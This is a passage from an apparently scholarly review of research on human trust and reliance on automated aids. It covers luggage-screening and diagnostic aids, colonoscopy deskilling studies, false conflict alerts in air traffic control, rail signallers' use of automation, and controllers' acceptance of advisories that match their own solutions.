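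In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan tested how background information about an automated aid affected 40 psychology students' trust in it. The students looked at 400 simulated X-ray images of luggage, a fifth of which contained a knife, and the aid reported whether it had found one. It was right 70% of the time in one half of the session and 90% in the other. One group heard only that they would have an aid. The other also learned how it had been developed, what it did, and that it was new and unproven. The informed students gave it an average trust rating of 6.9, compared with 5.6 from the uninformed students. When the aid was right 70% of the time, the informed students agreed with 74% of its reports that there was no knife, while the uninformed students agreed with 63%. When it was right 90% of the time, the two groups agreed with these reports at nearly the same rate.

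Madhavan calls the informed students' more frequent agreement with the aid a more appropriate use of it. The aid was wrong three times in ten, so agreeing with it more often is an improvement only if the students would have done worse without it. The results do not show whether the informed students found more knives, because Madhavan analysed only trust and agreement.

Alarcon and Capiola (2025), in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, apply performance, process and purpose to black-box AI. In their model, an explanation of a system's reasons and data shapes what users think of its process, while information about its safety and accuracy shapes what they think of its performance. The model distinguishes between what the machine displays, how the user interprets it, and the mental model the user forms. An expert and a novice could therefore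 read the same explanation and understand the system differently. The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiment. It also cites research showing that fewer than 1% of studies of explainable AI examine how users interact with it.

### Knowing the task, the tool or the technology

An operator can have expertise in the task, the tool or AI without having the others. A controller who has separated aircraft for 20 years may never have used a new conflict tool. Her experience helps her recognise a bad answer, but a colleague who has tested the tool for a year knows where it fails, and so when to expect one. Both may be unfamiliar with how a neural network learns. Knowledge of AI might help them anticipate a failure that nobody has seen yet, such as poor results on traffic unlike the training data.

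Studies can appear to contradict one another because they compare different kinds of experience. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did. The pilots were also more familiar with automation, so the result may have little to do with flying skill and may not contradict Tseng and Fogg's description of experts as strict. Zuboff's study of mills offers some support for this reading, because operators who had already worked with computer systems accepted automation more readily.

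Some researchers rely on people's own judgment of their expertise instead of measuring it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), which concerns AI that sometimes declines to give advice, defines "experts" as people who consider themselves experts, with no professional qualification required. This is a reasonable way to study confidence but a poor guide to licensed operators, who may be more or less confident than their record justifies.

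There is less evidence about knowledge of AI. In one of the experiments by Logg and colleagues described below, people who reported more certainty about what an algorithm is took less advice, whether they thought the advice came from an algorithm or from people. This reported certainty measures how well people think they understand the technology, and it may partly measure general self-assurance.

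*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a better test, a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some received a language model's suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and the others received the unaltered suggestions. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately, so the course did not make them immune. It may still have helped, but the trial could not show this because it included no untrained physicians.

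### Professionals who discount advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports an often cited comparison of professionals and lay people. The participants were 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public. Each participant estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the probability of three events, including Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. Participants then saw advice and could revise their answers. Everyone received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

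The study measured weight on advice, which is how far a participant moves from her first answer towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first says 40%, sees advice of 20% and settles on 30% has moved half the distance, so her weight on advice is 0.5. Members of the public gave the advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The professionals gave it little weight either way.

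The professionals discounted advice from people as well as from algorithms, although this result is often taken to show that experts distrust algorithms. They seem to have preferred their own judgement, much as Lee and Moray's rule about trust and self-confidence would predict. Lay people do this too. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 88% of participants chose to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than a stranger's, but only 66% chose the algorithm's estimate over their own.

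The professionals' forecasts were also less accurate than the public's when the advice carried the algorithm label, and Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the advice hurt them. The evidence is weak because only three forecasts counted. Logg and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The advice scored 0.08 on a question about Tesla's car deliveries and 0.42 on one about Britain's departure from the EU. The third question was whether a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016. The advice put the probability at 12%, but a government did so days before the deadline, and the advice scored 1.55. Its average over the three questions was 0.68, worse than the 0.5 a person would have scored by answering 50% every time.

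Three events are too few to show whether the advice deserved more weight. The professionals' expertise is also uncertain, since they averaged only 3.7 on a 1-to-7 scale of how often they made forecasts at work, compared with 2.3 for the public.

### When an expert should overrule the machine

Simple arithmetic shows why the relative accuracy of the person and the aid matters. Suppose an aid answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether two aircraft will lose separation, and is right 90% of the time. Working alone, a novice is right 70% of the time and an expert 95%. Each decides on an answer before seeing the aid's.

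When the novice and the aid disagree, one of them must be right. The aid is right and the novice wrong in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of all cases. The novice is right and the aid wrong in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. The aid is therefore right in 27 out of every 34 disagreements, or 79%. If a is the aid's accuracy and p is the person's, the general formula is:

share of disagreements in which the aid is right = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

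The table gives the results per 1,000 cases.

| | Only the aid is right | Only the person is right | Share of disagreements in which the aid is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (70%) with a 90% aid | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| Expert (95%) with a 90% aid | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Expert (95%) with a 98% aid | 49 | 19 | 72% |

The novice should usually follow the 90% aid when they disagree, but the expert should usually keep her own answer. In 1,000 cases, the expert makes 50 errors if she always keeps her own answer and 100 if she always follows the aid. She has no better policy than to reject the aid in every disagreement, including the 45 in which it is right, unless she can tell those 45 cases from the other 95. Low reliance by experts is therefore not in itself a bias, though an observer might call it one. With the 98% aid, always keeping her own answer would be a mistake, because following the aid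 would cut her errors from 50 to 20.

The expert can still gain from the weaker aid if she has some idea of when it is right. She and the aid are both wrong in only 5 cases per 1,000, so she would be right 99.5% of the time if she settled every disagreement correctly. But she gains as long as, when they disagree, she is more than about twice as likely (95 ÷ 45) to accept the aid's answer when it is right as when it is wrong.

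An expert can benefit from an aid that is less accurate than she is if she knows her own weak spots. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper about medicine, points out that a clinician with long experience may know little about a particular kind of case. Suppose an expert is right 98% of the time in the familiar cases that make up nine-tenths of her work and 68% of the time in the rest, for an overall accuracy of 95%. The aid is right 90% of the time in both. If she follows it only in the unfamiliar cases, her accuracy rises to 97.2%.

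These percentages assume that the question has only two possible answers, both equally likely beforehand, and that each party is equally accurate whichever answer is correct. They also assume that the expert's errors are independent of the aid's, which is doubtful because some cases are hard for everyone and an operator may rely on the same faulty sensor as the model. If both were wrong in 30 cases per 1,000 instead of 5, the aid would be right in 22% of their disagreements instead of 32%. Whichever is more accurate overall would still be right in more of the disagreements, because the number of cases in which only the expert is right, minus the number in which only the aid is right, always equals the difference between their total numbers of correct answers.

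The rarity of faults can affect how often the aid is right when it disagrees with the expert. If only one case in 100 involves a real fault, an aid that is 90% accurate is right in about one in 210 of the cases where it reports a fault and the expert sees none.

The arithmetic also gives every error equal weight. A controller may sensibly turn an aircraft because of a warning she thinks is probably false, since a needless turn only wastes a little fuel and a missed conflict could kill people.

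### Experts with better and worse aids

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with novices recruited online as they made tutoring decisions with an AI's suggestions. The novices followed the AI more and were more accurate overall, though it also misled them more when it was wrong. The tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions. Given the calculation above, one would expect these results if the AI was better at this task than the tutors, in which case their scepticism cost them accuracy. A worse AI could have reversed the result, so one can't infer from it that novices use AI better in general.

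Skilled quiz players seem to have judged their AI rather well. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), they answered questions with an AI in a competitive game and could mute it in exchange for a penalty. They missed useful help in 3.9% of opportunities and let the AI mislead them in 1.7%. The difference may reflect a tendency to distrust the AI, or the AI could have been right more often than wrong, which would give players more good help to miss. Stronger players had better calibrated trust, with a gap of 8% compared with 22% for weaker players. Trust also improved by 10% between the first and seventh rounds. Quizzes suit this kind of learning because players soon find out who was right, whereas an operator who rejects a correct reactor diagnosis may discover the mistake much later, if at all.

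Experts can also trust a machine too much. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the product a good reputation, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience protected them only partly.

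The radiologists were perhaps less careless than they appear from these figures. Ten correct suggestions in a row gave them some reason to trust the product. It then failed far more often than Sánchez thinks real systems do, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment is still a warning for any site that introduces a tool with a run of easy cases.

Another medical trial shows experts gaining almost nothing from an AI that outperformed them. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual resources. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4. The language model alone scored 92%, and newer models have long since overtaken it. The scores are marks for reasoning rather than shares of correct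 answers, so the formula does not apply directly, but the physicians could clearly have gained from good advice.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. They did not test these explanations, and only the last two involve the physicians' judgement of the advice. Sánchez's explanation, also untested, is that some outputs are much easier to check than others. A doctor can inspect a spot that the software has marked on an image, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Similarly, a controller can check a proposed climb more easily than a reactor operator can check a fault diagnosis.

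### Whether using AI erodes the skill to check it

An expert can overrule a bad aid only if she can still do the task well without it. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators lose manual skill when a machine does the work, and researchers have recently begun to measure whether AI has the same effect on judgement. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose a skill they had, from never-skilling, in which trainees never acquire the skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it. It also describes mis-skilling, in which people learn the AI's mistakes. A tool could therefore leave the next generation of experts less skilled even if it did not harm today's.

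The most direct evidence comes from medicine, and nearly all of it from colonoscopy. Endoscopists are doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the video during the examination. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

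Each of these doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the researchers quoted in The Hospitalist, who had expected experience to offer more protection. The researchers also reported that detection rates fell more at centres where they had started higher. Better doctors might have had more skill to lose, but chance can produce the same pattern, since a centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three.

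Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, and suggested that the extra workload might have contributed to the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the analysis did not account for.

A prospective trial published in June 2026 also provides direct evidence on loss of skill, although Sánchez's later review treats the Polish study as the only such evidence. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among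 the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, the last figure was hardly better than the first. The six experienced doctors' rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, so the AI did not noticeably help them or leave them worse afterwards.

The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Rates after the AI were lower than before it for three of the six and higher for the rest. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, in one case only 14.

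Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using AI. That would help little in a control room where the AI runs every day and fails without warning, since the first minutes after a failure matter most.

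People may also leave a skill unused without having lost it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Testing staff only without the AI would not reveal this problem.

The evidence outside medicine is weaker. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* cites several studies in which people who used generative AI more scored lower on critical thinking. These correlations cannot show whether using AI weakened people's critical thinking or weaker critical thinkers used AI more.

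Controllers and reactor operators would be easier to study than people in most professions, because they already take regular tests. If examiners ran part of each test with the AI switched off and part with it giving wrong answers, they could see whether controllers and operators were losing their skills or only failing to use them.

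## 2001 to 2025: Controllers and alerts that are often false

Controllers have long worked with an automated aid that is often wrong. A conflict alert warns them that two aircraft are about to come too close, but many of these warnings need no action. As the calculation in the last section showed, an expert who is more accurate than an aid should usually keep her own answer when the two disagree. But a conflict alert is meant for moments when she has no answer because she has not noticed the problem. If she learns to ignore the alarm after hundreds of false alerts, she may also ignore a real one.

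### How a conflict alert works

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned a study of its alerts after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) explains that a conflict alert activates when the projected paths of two controlled aircraft are about to lose separation. In its simplest form, the program takes each aircraft's position and speed from the radar, extends both tracks in straight lines for a couple of minutes, and checks whether the aircraft would come too close both horizontally and vertically. If so, it marks the pair on the radar display, and in some facilities an alarm also sounds. FAA procedure requires the controller to find the reason for the alert without delay and take appropriate action.

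The projection becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes. Suppose an aircraft flies at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, and the program's estimate of its direction is 3 degrees off. The predicted position is about 0.8 miles out after 2 minutes and more than 8 miles out after 20, which exceeds the 5-mile minimum. Planning tools that look this far ahead therefore need flight plans and weather data as well as radar.

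A straight line also leaves out what the pilot is going to do. Suppose aircraft A is level at 34,000 feet and aircraft B, whose track crosses A's, is climbing through 31,500 feet at 1,500 feet per minute. The controller has told B to level off at 33,000 feet, which keeps the required 1,000 feet between them. The program assumes that B will keep climbing, which would take it through A's level in 1 minute and 40 seconds, and gives an alert. The controller knows about the instruction and considers the alert false. But if B's pilot misheard the instruction, the alert is true, though it looks the same to the controller. Allendoerfer and colleagues list the use of intentions in the alert calculation as a subject for future research.

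During a handover between sectors, the system may briefly treat an aircraft as the next controller's responsibility while the pilot is still talking to the previous one. An alert could then reach a controller who can't yet give that pilot an instruction.

### Why an accurate program gives mostly false alerts

Suppose an alert system catches 99% of real conflicts and wrongly flags 2% of safe pairs of aircraft. Whether a controller can believe its alerts depends on how common conflicts are among the pairs it monitors. The table shows the results for 100,000 pairs.

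| | 1 pair in 100 is a conflict | 1 pair in 1,000 is a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflicts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 990 | 99 |
| False alerts | 1,980 | 1,998 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 33% | 4.7% |

In the first case one alert in three is real, and in the second about one in 21. The program is equally good in both. If b is the share of pairs that are real conflicts, h the share of conflicts the program catches and f the share of safe pairs it wrongly flags, the formula is:

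share of alerts that are real = b·h / [b·h + (1 − b)·f]

Catching every conflict instead of 99% of them would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 4.7% to 4.8%. To make half the alerts real when conflicts are that rare, designers would have to cut the share of safe aircraft pairs wrongly flagged from 2% to about 0.1%. They can do this by requiring stronger evidence before the program gives an alert, but then it misses some conflicts and warns later of others.

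It may not be worth waiting until a conflict is more certain before alerting the controller. If missing a conflict is 1,000 times as bad as making a controller look at a safe pair of aircraft, the program should give an alert whenever the chance of a conflict is above about 1 in 1,000. Most of its alerts may therefore be false even if it weighs the two errors correctly.

Controllers also make the alert look less reliable when they resolve conflicts before the program detects them. Suppose 1 pair of aircraft in 100 would come into conflict if nobody intervened, and controllers resolve nine out of ten of these conflicts early. Only about 1 pair in 1,000 is then left for the program to catch, so the share of alerts that are real falls from a third to a twentieth, even though the software hasn't changed.

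### What controllers did when alerts sounded

Allendoerfer and colleagues collected system data and voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts from 5 en route and 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic around airports. They compared the time of each alert with what controllers told pilots. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the en route alerts and 44% of the terminal ones. None of these cases led to an operational error, the category in which the FAA recorded losses of separation by controllers.

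When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. Many alerts (31% en route and 36% in terminal facilities) were so short that the controller must already have dealt with the problem or it must have gone away on its own. From these figures, Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, meaning they were valid by the program's rules but not useful to the controller. For a separate alarm that warns of aircraft flying too low, the estimate was 87% to 97%.

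An alert can be correct and still be a nuisance. If a controller sees two aircraft converging and turns one of them, and the alert sounds as the turn begins, it identifies a real problem but comes too late to help. Late alerts need a different remedy from inaccurate ones, because better radar would not help a program that waits longer than the controller does.

The FAA study warns that frequent nuisance alerts interrupt other work, reduce trust and may make controllers less sensitive to genuine alerts. It recommends alerts that become more conspicuous as the danger grows, and a snooze button that silences an alert unless the situation gets worse. The records support the concern about interruptions better than the concern about reduced sensitivity, since controllers who ignored an alert seem to have been right to do so in every case.

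West African upper airspace is a more extreme case. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a review in which experts judged 313 of 315 short-term conflict alerts false. The alerts came roughly once a day over 11 months, and the two real ones were far too few for controllers to learn what a real alert looks like. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* explains that controllers also had accurate tools for anticipating conflicts, so they did not depend on the faulty alarm. But if a false alarm shares its sound with warnings that are usually right, controllers may start to disregard those too.

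### Whether false alerts hide the true ones

Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), a laboratory paper, separates two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and false alarms reduce it. Reliance, as alarm researchers use the word, is carrying on with other work while the alarm is silent, and missed events reduce it. (Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly.) A controller whose conflict alert never misses a conflict but is usually false would therefore be expected to respond slowly when it sounds and worry little when it is silent.

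*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect in working control centres, using radar tracks surrounding 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. For each alert, the researchers recorded whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, how long the response took and whether the aircraft lost separation. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. But at facilities with a higher share of false alerts, controllers were no more likely to miss true ones, respond late or let aircraft lose separation. As in the FAA study, controllers often acted before the alert.

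The 47% is consistent with the FAA's estimate of 81% to 87%, because the FAA also counted correct alerts that came too late to be useful. The two studies may not be independent. Both cover five en route facilities, and Wickens commented on the FAA's analysis, so some of the alerts may be the same.

The field result is reassuring, but a radar track shows only what the aircraft did. If a controller checks the two aircraft after an alert and correctly decides to do nothing, the track is the same as if she had ignored the alert. A turn she had already planned may look like a prompt response. The result also comes from only five facilities. If each counts as one observation, a correlation between false alerts and slow responses would have to be above about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so a moderate cry-wolf effect could have gone unnoticed. Facilities also differ in other ways, and one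 with many false alerts may have heavier traffic and more practised controllers.

Still, there are good reasons to expect false alerts to reduce trust less in a control centre than in a laboratory. In many alarm experiments, participants have a second task and lose points if they look away from it to check an alarm. A controller's main task is to watch the aircraft that the alert is about, so she can check the alert with a glance. She also usually knows why an alert is false, whereas a student who sees an unexplained false alarm can conclude only that the alarm is unreliable. If the controller told B to level off at 33,000 feet and then gets an alert about B's climb, she can infer that the program has no record of her instruction. That gives her no reason to trust its next alert about two level aircraft any less.

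The FAA requires controllers to evaluate every alert, whatever they think of it, and a controller who ignored a true one could lose her job or be partly responsible for deaths. Wickens and colleagues measured behaviour, and these controllers quite possibly distrusted their alerts but responded anyway.

### Aids that are usually right

An aid that rarely fails may cause a worse problem. *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports two experiments with experienced, fully qualified controllers. The experiments simulated "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots and controllers share decisions about an aircraft's path, and a decision aid pointed out conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In the second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting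 one particular conflict without it.

This is evidence of overreliance in licensed controllers, which the alert records could not provide. It comes from one simulated conflict, so it does not show how often controllers would miss conflicts with a real aid, or whether those misses would outweigh the aid's benefits in other cases. But it fits Bainbridge's argument that people do badly as a backup for a machine that normally works.

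The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they appear to. A controller has no reason to stop watching the radar when half of her conflict alerts are false, but she may stop if an aid has been right all morning, and then she may not have looked at the aircraft for some time when it is wrong. If this explanation is right, improving an aid's accuracy could make its remaining errors harder to catch. Nobody has tested this by giving the same controllers both kinds of aid, and the two systems also differ in what they do and how far ahead they predict.

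Monitoring traffic instead of controlling it may itself be harmful. Metzger and Parasuraman reported in 2001 that controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored traffic. In an FAA simulation with four 30-minute scenarios, controllers who only monitored felt less busy but knew less about the state of the traffic, and this loss was greater with more aircraft. They believed that their awareness had not changed, so asking controllers whether a new system has reduced their awareness may not reveal a loss.

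### European guidance on trust

In 2003 EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air navigation safety, published *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* for the staff who design and simulate new air traffic management (ATM) systems. In it, Kelly, Boardman and colleagues pointed out that controllers have always had to trust their radar, radio and procedures, and to trust pilots to follow instructions. Kelly and colleagues expected trust to matter more with computer tools because it may be harder to gain and easier to lose.

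The guidance's main recommendation is to aim for calibrated trust, which means high trust in a reliable system and low trust in an unreliable one. The guidance was not mandatory. It reviews earlier research, much of it from outside air traffic control, and does not report a new test.

The guidance treats automation as a matter of degree, using Sheridan's ten levels, which run from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, at level 5 it carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. A conflict alert is hard to place on this scale because it identifies a problem without proposing any action. A single rating of "trust in automation" would not distinguish a controller who misses a conflict because she trusted the system to alert her from one who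 approves a bad instruction because she trusted a level 5 tool.

Trust was one of seven concerns in the wider EUROCONTROL project, along with awareness of the traffic, teamwork, changing skills, recovery from failures, workload and the age of controllers. These overlap with trust in practice. For example, a controller who knows she could recover from a tool's failure risks less by relying on it.

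### How controllers judge colleagues and machines

Doctoral research completed at Trinity College Dublin in 2005 examined what controllers look for when deciding whether to trust a colleague or a piece of equipment. It combined observation in control centres with questionnaires, interviews and focus groups. The resulting model has three parts. "Self" covers the controller's confidence in herself and her general attitude to other people and technology. "Belief" covers what she expects of the colleague or machine, above all competence. "Control" covers the formal and informal rules that limit what either can do.

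French, Irish and Italian controllers described competent colleagues and competent technology, sorted the descriptions and compared them in pairs. This produced a scale of the qualities' importance, but the order differed between nationalities. Evidence that persuades controllers in one country may therefore not persuade those in another.

In the final test, Irish and Italian controllers read ten short stories about a controller at work. The stories varied the competence of colleagues or technology, according to the scales, but this made no significant difference to whether readers chose to trust them. Readers did rate a colleague or machine as more trustworthy when they also rated it as more competent. This correlation is weak support for the model, because the two questions may be nearly the same, as they were in the experiments with the simulated dairy. The thesis also defined trust as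 a choice to act on someone's words, actions or decisions, which is closer to what Lee and See call reliance. People can consider a colleague competent and still check her work because the rules require it.

David Hopkin, a specialist in the human factors of air traffic control, argued in 1995 that new equipment can remove the signs controllers use to judge what to trust. When two pilots called at once on an older radio, the controller heard a squeal and knew that she had missed a call. Newer systems pick the stronger signal and suppress the other, so the sound is clearer but the controller may never learn that the second pilot spoke. When a pilot sends a text message instead of speaking, she can't hear the hesitation that might have shown he had not understood. In both cases an engineer improved the output and hid evidence about its reliability, which can also happen when designers tidy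 a conflict display.

### Trust contours

Procter and Rouncefield studied how controllers use the evidence that remains. Besides watching work in the two British operations rooms, they observed trainees in simulators and spoke with instructors at a national training college. Their discussions, including those with the 12 controllers, averaged about an hour. They recorded and transcribed the discussions, then looked for common themes. The work was part of Project Bluebird, which is also developing AI agents to control traffic. A 1992 study of British controllers had found little to report about trust in technology, perhaps because controllers then worked mainly with radar and paper strips.

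One tool shows controllers possible conflicts for an aircraft they want to move to a higher altitude. A controller said "at least half" of these were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". This estimate is close to the 47% in the American records, though it is one person's impression of a different tool.

Weeding out false alerts can be very effective. In the earlier example, 1 pair in 100 is a conflict, so 10,000 pairs produce 99 correct alerts and 198 false ones. If a controller dismisses nine-tenths of the false alerts and only 2% of the correct ones, about 83% of the alerts she acts on are real, compared with a third of all the alerts she receives. But she has also dismissed about two real conflicts, which she then needs to notice some other way.

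Controllers learn to do this partly from their own mistakes and partly from each other. One described having been "caught out here before" and so watching more closely in such situations. British controllers work in watches, groups that share the same shifts, and they discuss which shortcuts and tools their colleagues use and why. Watches differ in how they use the same equipment, so a controller who moves to another watch may find colleagues who trust a tool in different situations, and at least one of the watches may be wrong about when to trust it.

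Procter and Rouncefield call the resulting pattern trust contours. They show where a controller trusts a tool more or less, as contour lines on a map show where the ground is higher or lower. She adjusts these boundaries as she gains experience. She may accept the tool's warnings about level aircraft almost at once, but check the instruction she gave a climbing aircraft before believing a warning about it. Under EUROCONTROL's scheme, she would have to place the whole tool in one of four combinations.

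The idea resembles what Lee and See call specificity. Procter and Rouncefield add an account of how working controllers arrive at it as a group, over years.

Controllers can misjudge which alerts are safe to dismiss, and the most dangerous errors are hard to discover. Controllers who usually see false alerts about aircraft that level off in time may learn to dismiss that kind of alert quickly. This works until a pilot fails to level off, which is when the alert is most useful. Such failures are rare, so hundreds of correct dismissals can strengthen an unsafe habit. A centre whose software logged each alert and its outcome could check for such habits quite easily, and see which of its controllers' rules of thumb are worth teaching to trainees.

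### Rail signallers who know their automation

British rail signallers, who set the routes for trains, seemed to judge automation differently from the dairy students. Their automated system, which had been in use for decades, set routes from the timetable and decided which late train should go first. It did not display which route it would set next, so signallers had to predict this from experience. They could switch the system off completely, block it on one section of track, or set a route themselves before it did.

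The researchers watched signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres, for 90 minutes at a time, and recorded their activity every five seconds. The 21 signallers had each used the system for at least five years. On average they spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on nothing related to signalling, but monitoring ranged from 16% to 73%. In 24 sessions, only one signaller chose not to use the automation.

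Signallers agreed that the system worked well on normal days, and mostly thought it did badly during disruption. Most considered it less competent than themselves. They still let it set most routes and intervened where they expected it to choose badly, much as the controllers did. A simple comparison of trust with self-confidence, such as Lee and Moray's, would predict that they would work by hand. The dairy students could choose only between manual and automatic control of a pump, so they had fewer ways to use what they knew about the automation's weaknesses.

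After each session the signallers rated 19 statements about the system. Those who intervened least were more likely than those who intervened most to say that they trusted it and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ significantly, although the trust of Muir and Moray's students had depended mainly on competence. Everybody in a working signalling centre knows that the system is good at ordinary traffic, so opinions of its competence may vary too little to explain who intervenes. Signallers who monitored more did not trust the system less, whereas the students had watched a pump more closely when they distrusted it.

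The result suggests that understanding matters to experts, but the statistics are fragile. The researchers compared groups of five to eight people on 19 statements and three kinds of behaviour, making 57 comparisons. Nine were significant, when about three would be expected by chance. The signallers also rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict the next route. Their behaviour varied more than one would expect of a settled habit. One signaller, observed at the same workstation on two days when the trains ran smoothly, intervened much more on one day than on the other.

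## 2011 to 2022: Advice that matches a controller's own solutions

Unlike a conflict alert, an advisory proposes an instruction, so a controller may reject it even when she agrees that there is a conflict. She may not see why the tool proposed that instruction, or she may have planned a different one. A display that shows the reasons for an advisory might help in the first case, but in the second it might only make the disagreement clearer.

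Earlier tools had given researchers reason to suspect that controllers would disagree with automated advice. *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis (Westin, 2017), describes small trials of a EUROCONTROL tool that listed several solutions to each conflict, modelled on those most controllers would choose. Controllers hesitated to accept them and spent a lot of time searching the list for one they preferred. Their preferences also depended on where they worked. Controllers in Lisbon tended to turn aircraft, while those in Malmö tended to change altitude.

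### What counts as a match

Suppose aircraft A and B are converging at right angles, at the same altitude and speed. The controller can turn A behind B, turn B behind A, or turn both slightly. Many controllers prefer to turn one behind the other because they can then monitor the pair less. Others turn both so that the two flights share the delay. An algorithm might choose any of these, depending on how it weighs fuel, distance and other criteria. A controller who always turns one aircraft may therefore object to an advisory that turns both, even if she understands it.

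Westin defines strategic conformance as the degree to which the automation's solution and apparent underlying operations match the person's. The operations are "apparent" because the controller sees only the output and has to guess how the tool produced it. If the tool turns aircraft A behind aircraft B, as she would have done, she will probably assume that it reached the solution the same way she would. A matching solution can therefore make a black box seem understandable without revealing anything about how it works.

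### Controllers' own solutions in disguise

Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested the idea in a European project called MUFASA, which Borst (2011) outlined in its first year. No program could solve conflicts exactly as a particular controller would, so the researchers recorded controllers' solutions and later presented them as a machine's.

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part, including three trainees and one tower controller. They had an average of only 2.5 years' experience. In the first week they solved conflicts by hand in short simulated scenarios. About three weeks later they worked with what they believed was an automated aid, and had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. Half of the advisories repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict differently but safely.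 The researchers had rotated the traffic patterns and renamed the entry and exit points, and controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 256 | 256 |
| Accepted | 192 (75.0%) | 145 (56.6%) |
| Rejected | 64 (25.0%) | 111 (43.4%) |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Controllers also said they agreed more with their own solutions. The display was the same for both kinds of advisory and explained neither, so opacity cannot account for the difference. Controllers rejected some of the advice because they would have done something else. The experiment does not show that opacity is harmless, though, because it did not test advisories that came with reasons.

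The published counts contain small inconsistencies. They imply 32 advisories per controller, although the thesis describes 16 runs with the aid for each controller. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a web page about the follow-up project, gives 61 rejections of controllers' own solutions, while the thesis gives 64. The thesis's figure is more convincing because its two acceptance counts add up to its reported total of 337.

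Traffic affected acceptance as much as whether the advice matched the controller's own solution. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in the busier scenarios and 57.0% in the quieter ones. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, a high acceptance rate may partly reflect how busy controllers are.

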